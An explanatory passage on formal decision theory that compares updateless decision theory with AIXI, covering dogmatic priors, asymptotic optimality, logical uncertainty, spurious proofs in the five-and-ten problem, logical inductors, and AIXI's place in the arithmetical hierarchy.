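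For example, let *t* count weeks and let *f*(*t*) be *t* − 10, or 0 for the first ten weeks. The agent's decisions then rest on beliefs that are ten weeks out of date. In the weekly mugging with a single coin, it pays for ten weeks. In week 11 its beliefs include the result of the toss, and it stops, having lost $1,000. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would always decide before updating on the latest toss, so it could keep paying and collecting. An ordinary updating agent, with *f*(*t*) = *t*, also meets the condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee any of UDT's advantages. How slowly *f* should grow is left open.

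The main objection to eventual learning, which Demski attributes to an imaginary critic, is that UDT does something that looks bad in one world only when it has a good reason to do so elsewhere, and eventual learning requires the agent to eventually ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. In Demski's example, we know exactly what people value and have narrowed down the right prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. An AI could work out which is which, and we would obviously want it to do so and then use the right one instead of compromising between the two forever. Demski thinks that we are in a similar position, because we are still finding out which prior we endorse.

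This argument is persuasive about the prior we would give a machine, but it gives the machine no way to tell a correction to its prior from ordinary evidence. Demski also doesn't insist that rationality requires eventual learning, and uses the requirement mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn.

An earlier, narrower form of the idea appears in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, which considers agents that come to think of possibilities that had never occurred to them. Such an agent can't update in the usual way, because its prior gave these possibilities no probability, so it has to write a new prior. Macé and colleagues showed that such an agent can't in general both do what is best by its prior and be safe from others who exploit its discoveries.

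Soto sees the same kind of trade-off in any updateless agent that has to deal with others. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If your policy is to swerve when you see that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel, you give them a reason to do so, but if you ignore what they do, you avoid being bullied and may crash. Which policy is better depends on what you expect of other drivers, and an updateless agent has to settle this from its prior. Agents with different priors may therefore commit to policies that together lead to bad outcomes. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to avoid this, but Soto has found no convincing argument that they would.

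One commenter under Soto's post proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. That agent would pay Omega in the coin-flip version of the problem but not in the version that uses a digit of π, which addresses Wyeth's worry about mathematics. Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted that a sharp line separates the two kinds of information, and that other agents might still benefit from not updating on calculations.

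#### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's 2024 post also sketches a way to pay Omega some of the time. Suppose that Omega will visit five times and an agent starts with $500. If the agent maximises its average balance, it pays every time. If it instead maximises the product of its final balances in the heads and tails worlds, as in a bargain where neither side can be left with nothing, it pays twice and then stops. Paying twice leaves $300 on heads and $20,500 on tails, a product of 6.15 million, compared with 6.10 million for paying three times and zero for paying five times.

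Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses and assigns each a fallback, which is how well an agent that simply updated would do under that hypothesis. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over these fallbacks. In the rainbows and puppies case, any policy that beats the fallback under one hypothesis does worse than the fallback under the other. No trade would benefit both, so the agent makes whatever its makers turn out to value.

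### The same test for AIXI

AIXI discards refuted hypotheses but, as the levers showed earlier, it may never put a bad belief to the test.

Suppose lever B always gives a reward of 0.6, while lever A gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. A Bayesian agent assigns a 10% probability to A always giving 1, and each cycle of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Pulling B forever is worth 6, while trying A once and then choosing the better lever is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86. The agent therefore never pulls A, even if doing so would have been worth 10. This happens even though the levers are deterministic and the agent gives positive weight to both of the only two hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, pointed out that Bayesian agents can fail even in cases this simple. They studied agents that act on optimistic hypotheses instead,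 which would try A immediately.

A universal prior doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter showed how to build one that makes AIXI follow almost any policy.

1. Pick a computable policy π, such as "always pull B", and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as AIXI's original mixture for as long as the agent follows π. After any departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
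3. Make a new prior that gives ν 1/ε times as much weight as the whole original mixture, which here means 100 times. This is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight.
4. Run AIXI with the new prior. While it follows π, ν and the original mixture predict its percepts equally well, so no percept ever changes the odds of 100 to 1.

If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, departing from π is worth at most 1/101, just under 0.01. AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call the prior that causes this the *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell keeps the agent obedient to an arbitrary doctrine. In their example of predicting a string of bits, this prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half.

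The dogmatic prior differs little from a sensible one. For ε = 0.01, any program in the original language needs at most seven extra bits in the new one. A difference of that size adds only a limited number of mistakes in pure prediction, but it can make an agent that acts keep choosing the wrong action for its whole life. Leike and Hutter regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

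Leike and Hutter's results also weaken some of the older claims for AIXI. Hutter had counted it as a merit that no other agent could do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. They also showed that under a suitably chosen universal prior, a policy of doing nothing comes very close to the highest possible average reward.

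#### Learning to act well in the long run

You might hope that AIXI would learn to act optimally if it lived long enough. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions of this hope. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment of some class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, which allows it to keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

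Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

They also proved that no agent that doesn't randomise can meet the strong standard, at least with a computable discount function. In one world, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. An agent that learns to do well there must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second world is the same until then, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so its percepts are the same in both worlds, and in the second it keeps getting 0.5 when it could have had at least 0.75.

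Adding exploration helps. Lattimore and Hutter built an agent similar to AIXI that explores less and less often but never stops, and it meets the weak standard for some ways of discounting the future. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. In the example with the 10% weight, this agent would soon try lever A. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) went further, with an agent that meets the strong standard with probability 1 in all computable environments if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. It explores at random, which the agents in the earlier proof couldn't do.

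Learning can seriously harm these agents, because an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible. By both standards, it would still be optimal afterwards, because once it is in a trap it does as well as any agent in that trap could. Leike and Hutter note that one such agent has to explore even when it knows that the result will very likely be harmful or dangerous.

### What each theory guarantees

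Despite all of this, AIXI's basic guarantee still holds: it earns the highest average reward under its own prior. Genewein and colleagues add that its prediction method makes the fewest mistakes by the same kind of average. The table compares the two theories' guarantees.

| | AIXI | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice by its own prior | Yes, by definition, for expected reward | Yes, by definition, for expected utility, as the mathematical intuition estimates it |
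| Correct forecasts, in the long run, for the policy it follows | Yes, with probability 1, if the true environment is in the mixture | Only if its world programs are environments of AIXI's kind and include the true one; there is no general theorem |
| Hypotheses that the evidence refutes stop affecting its choices | Always | Only if its policy makes no difference to what happens in them |
| Long-run behaviour as good as that of an agent that knows the truth | Not in all computable environments, but it does hold in some narrower classes | Not in general; Demski lists the conditions under which UDT learns as an open problem |

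One such narrower class for AIXI consists of environments where every situation can recur whatever the agent does, so no mistake is final. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all of this kind learns to act as well as possible, provided it also looks further and further ahead as it ages.

A UDT agent with AIXI's mixture as its world programs and reward as its utility would behave exactly as AIXI does, so the dogmatic prior would trap it too. UDT learns worse when its world programs are of the kind it was designed to handle, in which events depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere.

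More exploration can help AIXI overcome a dogmatic prior, because AIXI will learn that there is no hell once it pulls the forbidden lever. More exploration wouldn't help a UDT agent with the Lizard World problem, because that agent already knows it is on Earth.

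## What an updateless agent has to predict

UDT relies on a mathematical intuition to work out what would follow from each possible output. People often call this prediction, but it differs from both AIXI's forecasts and what Omega does. How well UDT maximizes expected utility by its own prior depends on how good this mathematical intuition is, and so far it has been a placeholder.

### Three uses of the word "prediction"

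In Newcomb's problem, AIXI forecasts its next percept by estimating how probable each amount of money is if it takes one box. When the percept arrives, AIXI can compare it with the forecast.

Omega forecasts how many boxes the agent will take. Omega is part of the puzzle, not either theory, so whoever writes the puzzle decides how accurate Omega is. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a program for counterfactual mugging in which a routine called Omega_Predict makes the forecast, but Dai doesn't show the routine's code.

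A UDT agent has to work out what such a routine, and the rest of the world program, would return if S gave a particular output. It can't check most of its answers afterwards, because S gives only one output for each input and nobody sees what the alternatives would have led to.

An updateless agent's prediction task is mathematical even if the agent knows the whole world program, because you can know a program's code without knowing what it will print. This ignorance is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that you know will print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. You could calculate the digit in a closed room, without looking at the screen.

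AIXI has no logical uncertainty because its definition gives it unlimited computation. The AIXI equation takes as given the output of every program for every sequence of actions. The video-game player in *Embedded Agency* may not know which game he is playing, but like AIXI, he knows what any given game would do in response to any series of button presses.

Ordinary probability theory makes the same assumption. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

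Unlimited computation makes UDT's problem worse in one way, because an agent that knows its own code and everything that follows from it also knows what it will do.

### Supposing something false

If S will take one box, then "S takes two boxes" is false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5, because S is a fixed program with a fixed input. To compare the two choices, the agent still has to work out what would follow if S took two boxes. Philosophers call this kind of impossible supposition a *counterpossible*.

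Logic is no help here, because everything follows from a falsehood. If S takes two boxes, it gets $1,000, and it also gets a visit from Santa Claus. Conditional probability fails as well. If the agent is certain that it won't take two boxes, then

$$P(\$1{,}000\mid\text{two boxes})=\frac{P(\$1{,}000\text{ and two boxes})}{P(\text{two boxes})}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

AIXI doesn't have this difficulty because its action is an input to the environment, so an environment program's output for either choice is an ordinary mathematical fact.

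People seem able to reason about impossible things. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. P = NP means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how the Internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and our account would still seem right after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. But nobody has a general method for telling which accounts of this kind are sensible.

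Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. They define what an agent should do by supposing that a mathematical function returns something other than what it really returns. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that they don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. He also doubted that the supposition had to be a mathematical falsehood.

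One could instead imagine a different program in the agent's place. People discussing such puzzles do this when they describe the problem and then try different agents in it. *Embedded Agency* points out that this already divides the world into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, and that making this division is "most of the work". An agent that knows only the physics of its world would have to find the hole itself, and there may be several.

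### Diagrams and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein compare two ways of making UDT precise. One starts from the diagrams that causal decision theorists use, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, a causal agent cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the action by hand and traces the effects. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this changes one twin's move without changing the other's, so the agent defects. The UDT version adds a point for the algorithm, with arrows to both moves, so setting the algorithm's output to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate.

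The diagram also works for an imperfect twin. Suppose the other player does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payouts, cooperating earns an average of 0.8 × $3 = $2.40 and defecting earns an average of 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $5 = $1.80, so the agent cooperates.

To draw the diagram, an agent would need to recognise its own algorithm even if it were written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. It would also need a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects others that are similar but not identical, such as a rival working from a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no such rule.

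Their other approach is to search for proofs. The agent has the code of the world program and its own code, a list of possible actions, and a list of outcomes from best to worst. It then does the following:

1. Take the best outcome, *u*, and go through the actions one by one.
2. For each action *a*, check whether arithmetic proves "if S outputs *a*, the world program returns *u*". If it does, output *a* and stop.
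3. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and try again.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for the agent is $5. There is no proof that either cooperating or defecting leads to $5, because the twin makes the same move. The agent then considers $3 and finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, so it cooperates.

Nobody has to tell this agent where it is in the world. If its code appears in three places, or in a form that is hard to recognize, a proof about what the world program returns has to account for that. This would remove much of the difficulty of finding S among the atoms, at least for worlds simple enough to prove things about. The method is of little use when the outcome depends on chance, and no program can always complete step 2, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define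 the best action, not to give a practical algorithm.

### How a valid proof can mislead

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice a worse problem. An agent may find a valid proof that an action is bad, but the proof works only because the agent won't take that action.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program outputs the value of the bill it chooses. In *Embedded Agency*, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to one amount, taking $10 leads to another, and the first amount is larger. If it finds such a proof, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10.

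If S searches for long enough, it always takes the $5 instead of the $10. Let φ (phi) be the sentence "if S takes $5 it gets $5, and if S takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that φ has a proof. The agent will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of φ is then true, because the world pays $5.
3. The second half is true as well. "S takes $10" is false, and a false statement implies anything, including that S gets nothing.
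4. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the agent and the world.
5. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can prove φ.
6. So φ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The argument contains no errors, and thinking for longer won't help the agent. Theorists call such a proof *spurious*. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives a more direct version, in which a malicious helper hands the agent a proof that some action is best. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes that action, but the proof is valid because the agent acts on it.

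The order of the search matters. An agent that looked for any proofs about the two bills, shortest first, would take the $10, because the true statements have very short proofs. But with an equivalent, more convoluted world program, the spurious proof could become the shortest, because it doesn't depend on how the world works.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why their procedure, which starts from the best outcome, avoids the trap when it reasons about itself. If arithmetic proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that really does lead to the best outcome. In every other case, the proofs it finds are genuine. But the procedure can still fail when it analyses a different program. Given an agent that always picks "low" from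 "high", "medium" and "low", it may report that "medium" would have been best, because anything follows from the false assumption that the agent picks "medium".

### The model with a halting oracle

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a forum post from December 2011, gets rid of spurious proofs by a different route. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. A program that looks for a proof stops only if there is one, so an agent with the oracle can find out whether a sentence has a proof. The author and Nesov proposed this agent:

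1. If the formal system proves that you won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find an amount *u* for which the system proves "if S outputs *a*, the world program returns *u*". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the largest amount.

In step 1, which the post calls "playing chicken with the universe", the agent takes an action if its formal system proves that it won't. If the system is sound, the agent never has to do this, because taking the action would make the proven statement false.

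In Newcomb's problem, the formal system can prove from the world program alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking two yields $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box yields $42. The agent can't take one box and get both $1,000,000 and $42, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By step 1 the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the correct amounts, and the agent takes one box.

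The agent avoids the error in the five-and-ten problem for the same reason. A proof that taking the $10 leads to $0 would amount to a proof that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking it.

Earlier versions without an oracle had to stop searching at an arbitrary maximum proof length. The oracle removes this limit and also ensures that the formal system can't prove what the agent will do, even though the world is deterministic. But no program can be a halting oracle. In the comments, the author also had no good account of games between agents with different payoffs, where an action may have no provable result and the agent would give up at step 2.

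### Probabilities for mathematics

Most real decisions don't come with proofs, and Dai's formula requires probabilities. *Embedded Agency* explains the problem with an obvious way to get them, which is to start with some probabilities for mathematical statements and update on each theorem as you prove it. No program can produce probabilities that agree with every consequence of arithmetic, so the agent starts without a correct hypothesis. As it proves more theorems, its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

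Garrabrant and colleagues found a better method by imagining a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another.

A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices don't let any trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, provided the trader's strategy runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of "reasonably fast"). Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger *n*. A trader could sell one share for each digit. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would gain an average of 40 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach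 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

Many other guarantees follow from this condition. A logical inductor learns when two claims are mutually exclusive and makes their probabilities add up to at most about 1, often long before it can settle either claim. It comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. In the limit, its probabilities are logically consistent, and it gives any string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives that string.

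Unlike Solomonoff's prior, a logical inductor can be written as a program. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by taking a list of all the fast traders and combining them into a single firm. Each trader has a limited budget, and those further down the list get less weight. On day *n*, the program tries sets of prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds one dollar, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on.

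A program that tries out price lists for an ever-growing number of traders is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". Some of the slowness is unavoidable. They prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate in advance how long it will take to become confident of a given theorem. Such a program could also be used to tell which sentences have proofs, which no program can do.

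#### Spurious beliefs about actions

An agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor may still take a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill instead. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how. Suppose the agent estimates the value of each bill from conditional bets, which the market cancels if the agent takes the other bill. A rich trader bets heavily that taking the $10 would bring nothing and that taking the $5 would bring $5. These bets move the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The market then cancels the absurd bets about the $10, and the bets about the $5 were accurate, so the trader loses no money and can do the same thing in the next round.

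One attempted solution is to make the agent occasionally take a random action, so that the absurd bets sometimes lose. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to foresee when this will happen, and suggests that an agent too sure of its action should take a different one. This is similar to "playing chicken with the universe", in which the agent takes a different action if it has proved which one it will take.

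Random actions don't always teach the agent the right lesson, as the security guard's job interview showed. Slight uncertainty about its own actions isn't enough either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent predicts that turning right would go badly because it would be insane at the time. If it always turns left for that reason, it never learns what is on the right.

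### A mugging with a digit of π

An agent that can be unsure about mathematics also has to decide whether to be updateless about it. Nesov raised this question in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) by replacing Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega has calculated that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 for an even digit.

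Before anyone calculates the digit, even and odd look equally likely, so agreeing to pay is worth as much as it was with a coin flip, even though the digit could never have been odd.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency favours paying anyway. An AI that treats the digit like a coin when it bets seems to need a permanent "logical prior", and must keep paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter replied that the problem isn't well defined. Suppose the agent checks the digit before Omega asks for money. If the digit were odd, Omega would have to work out what the agent would do after correctly verifying that it was even, which can't happen.

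This objection applies only when the agent does its own arithmetic. If Omega merely tells the agent "the digit is even" and the agent believes it, Omega can find out how the agent would respond by running the agent's code on that message, which gives a definite answer whatever the digit is.

Nobody has found a satisfactory logical prior for that case. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes an attempt that gives every complete theory of mathematics, including inconsistent ones, a quality equal to the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A statement then gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. This seemed fine until the researchers had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of π were different.

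Another attempt in the 2010s used universal inductors, which are related to logical inductors and assign probabilities to infinite bit strings. Each string encodes a complete list of true sentences. One part of the agent proves theorems, and another chooses the best policy for responding to whatever the first might prove, just as UDT 1.1 chooses a policy for responding to possible observations.

It failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world, but not about what a computation will output. The digits of π come from a short program, while a string that matches π for thousands of digits and then differs needs a longer one. If specifying which digit to change, and what to change it to, takes 17 extra bits, and the inductor weights strings as the universal prior does, the altered string gets 1/131,072 of the weight of π. The inductor has in effect worked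 out the digit before the agent can be updateless about it. Omega's $10,000 is therefore worth about 8 cents to the agent, which refuses to pay.

### Whether a UDT agent would leave itself alone

An updateless agent also has to predict its own later decisions, because otherwise it can't tell whether it should modify itself. Demski and colleagues sketch three results, each showing that under certain assumptions a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

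| Agent | Assumptions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | A policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour | The agent chooses everything at once, so it has no later decision to trust |
| UDT 1.0 | The same, and if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good by itself | This assumes away the coordination problems that UDT 1.0 is known to have |
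| UDT 1.0, reasoning about its own procedure | Each self-modification changes only one response and does no better than already having that response; the best response to one observation stays best when the agent optimises two together; the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, and it doesn't underestimate how good its other choices will be | The agent has to know how good a choice will be before knowing what the choice is |

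The argument for UDT 1.1 is that a robot gains nothing by rewiring itself with a soldering iron. It could instead pretend to use the iron and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would have. The two policies look the same from the outside, so by assumption they have the same expected utility.

The last result is more realistic because the agent only has to know how it will decide, not what it will do. Demski and colleagues compare the result's strongest assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The result also relies on the agent reasoning about its own probabilities, so they look to logical induction for a more believable version.

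Logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable UDT. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation, and an updateless agent would always act on those beliefs. Demski and colleagues want the agent to ignore them unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a mugging that costs $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails, using a coin of unknown bias that Omega first tosses a few times as a demonstration. Whether UDT uses the evidence from these tosses depends on whether Omega does. If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega averages over every demonstration you might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of which one you saw.

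Nobody knows how to get this behaviour for mathematical evidence. It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. One option is to treat all the agent's current beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those sentences, so it would not have a probability itself. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a good tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

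### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Dai thought this line of work had shown that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised. The field had gone from one major open problem to a long list, and most of the problems on it were far from solved.

Several items on the list concern mathematical prediction. Dai still didn't know how to define what would follow if S gave an output that it doesn't actually give, or how to make updatelessness about mathematics work. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and treat its link with other agents as a precise mathematical question. People can't do this, so it isn't clear how they should reason about such links.

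A UDT agent's utility function scores whole worlds, so the agent can't care about itself in particular, whichever copy it turns out to be. Humans do seem to care about themselves in this way.

Dai also worried about a population of mostly UDT agents with a few causal agents hidden among them. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. If 99% are UDT agents, they do better by cooperating, and with the earlier payouts they average $2.97. The causal agents defect and average $4.96. A causal agent in this population has no obvious reason to become a UDT agent, which makes it harder to call UDT an advance. One reply was that any agent does well when others wrongly believe their choices are linked to its own, and that this problem isn't specific to UDT.

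Another researcher accepted that the problems were open but argued that later work had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, even if none of the old attempts to formalise it was right. Dai was reluctant to put much weight on work at such an early stage because, in Dai's experience, an approach that looks close to solving a philosophical problem tends to run into new ones. Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance in its early days, partly because nobody yet knew how long its problems would last.

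## Which objections about computability apply to which theory

Dai's doubts are about mathematics that nobody yet knows how to do. A simpler objection to UDT is that no computer could ever run it. This is true of AIXI, and people who confuse the two theories also apply it to UDT, sometimes with good reason.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some problems that no program can solve are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the *arithmetical hierarchy*. A yes-or-no question's place in the hierarchy depends on how many unlimited searches it takes to state it, and on whether the first search is for one example ("there is") or covers every case ("for every").

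| Class | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computable (Δ₁) | Does this program stop within 1,000 steps? | Give the right answer and stop |
| Σ₁ ("there is") | Does this program ever stop? | Confirm a yes, but not always a no |
| Π₁ ("for every") | Does this program run forever? | Confirm a no, but not always a yes |
| Limit computable (Δ₂) | Does exactly one of these two programs stop? | Make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer |
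| Π₂ ("for every ... there is") | Does this program stop on every input? | In general, not even that |

Limit computation can answer whether exactly one of two programs stops. The computer runs both programs and starts with the guess "no". If one stops, it changes the guess to "yes", and if the other stops later, it changes it back. The guess changes at most twice, so it ends up right, but you may never know whether another change is coming. A computer with a halting oracle could answer every question that can be answered in the limit this way, without revising a guess. It still couldn't answer every Π₂ question. For example, to find out whether a program stops on every input, it would have to consult the oracle about infinitely many inputs.

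Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, place the problem of choosing an action at the following levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. An action is "nearly best" here if it comes from a policy whose expected reward is always within a small amount ε of the highest possible. Δ₃ is the class one level above limit computable.

| Agent | Finding the best action | Finding a nearly best action |
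|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Δ₃ | Limit computable |

AIXI's row is one step higher than the other in both columns because AIXI uses the universal mixture instead of a known environment. In both rows, the first column is one step higher than the second because finding the best action requires comparing values exactly.

#### The cost of the universal mixture

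You can estimate the total weight of the programs that produce a sequence of percepts by running every program in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever it produces that sequence, so the estimate can only rise. But AIXI needs the probability of the next percept, which is one such total divided by another, and the estimate of that ratio can rise or fall.

Suppose programs with a total weight of 0.010 have so far reproduced AIXI's history, and programs with 0.006 of that weight have then printed a reward. The estimated probability of a reward is 0.6. Some slower programs then reproduce the history and bring the total to 0.012, so the estimate falls to 0.5. If programs with another 0.003 of the weight then print a reward, it rises to 0.75. The estimates eventually converge, but there is never a margin of error for them.

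#### The cost of exact comparison

Suppose that turning left and turning right are both worth exactly 0.6. A program might estimate them at 0.61 and 0.59, then at 0.598 and 0.601, then at 0.6002 and 0.6001. Both estimates are converging to 0.6, but the action that looks better may keep changing forever. If the true values differed by even a billionth, the changes would eventually stop. Either action is fine in a tie, but the program can't determine that there is a tie.

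A program can avoid this by accepting a nearly best action. It keeps its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin, such as 0.01. Once every estimate is accurate to within 0.001, each switch improves the true value by at least 0.008, so the program can't cycle between actions and must eventually stop switching. The margin must be small enough to keep the total loss over AIXI's lifetime below ε.

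Exact comparison is difficult even for an agent that knows its environment completely, so the first row of the table lists "limit computable" rather than "computable".

#### A flaw in the original definition

Leike and Hutter found a second difficulty in Hutter's formula for an AIXI with an endless life, which gives a reward no value unless the environment keeps producing percepts forever. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 in each of the next million cycles, after which the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 in every cycle forever. If each cycle of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, the first button is worth almost 100 times as much as the second, but the formula values the first at zero. Calculating values with the formula also requires determining which programs never stop producing percepts, which is a Π₂ question.

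The repair weights each reward by the probability of the percepts up to that point and ignores what happens to the environment afterwards. The repaired formula, which the table uses, ranks the buttons correctly and is easier to compute.

The repair also weakens the objection that AIXI is not limit computable. With the original formula, finding AIXI's best action is at least as hard as any Π₂ question for some choices of programming language, so no program that keeps revising its guess can always settle on that action. For the repaired formula, Leike and Hutter list only a weaker lower bound, that the problem is at least as hard as the halting problem. This bound alone rules out a program that computes the action, but not one that approximates it. The obstacle to building an approximating program is ties between actions.

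AIXI with a fixed lifetime is computable in the formal sense. If it lives for exactly 50 cycles, for example, it has finitely many policies, so some program stores the best one as a lookup table, though nobody knows which table is right. But no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

#### Whether an ideal has to be approachable

Leike and Hutter propose that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it is useless as a guide to practice. Nearly optimal AIXI meets this standard, but exact AIXI doesn't. The standard is lenient because it sets no limit on how long an approximation can take to settle.

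An agent can be easier to compute than AIXI without being worse at learning. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to AIXI, during which it chooses actions to gain information. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, unlike AIXI, and Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version that keeps this property.

### Computable relatives of AIXI

Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps in each cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward, and ignores the programs for which it finds no proof. In each cycle it then follows the program with the highest estimate. Its running time doubles with every bit added to *l*, which makes it far too slow to use in practice.

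Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues developed, runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of small decision trees that predict the next bit from the last few, and it samples possible futures instead of searching them all. There are 458,330 trees that use at most five earlier bits, but a shortcut updates them all by changing only six sets of counts. The program learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. But it would never discover a pattern such as the digits of π, because no fixed number of recent bits determines the next one.

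Both programs leave out almost everything that the universal prior contains. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders of the prior therefore face a dilemma. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary programming language, defenders usually reply that all versions of it converge with enough data. They also say that computable approximations exist, in response to the objection that nobody can compute the prior itself. But different approximations don't always converge, so the second reply undermines the first.

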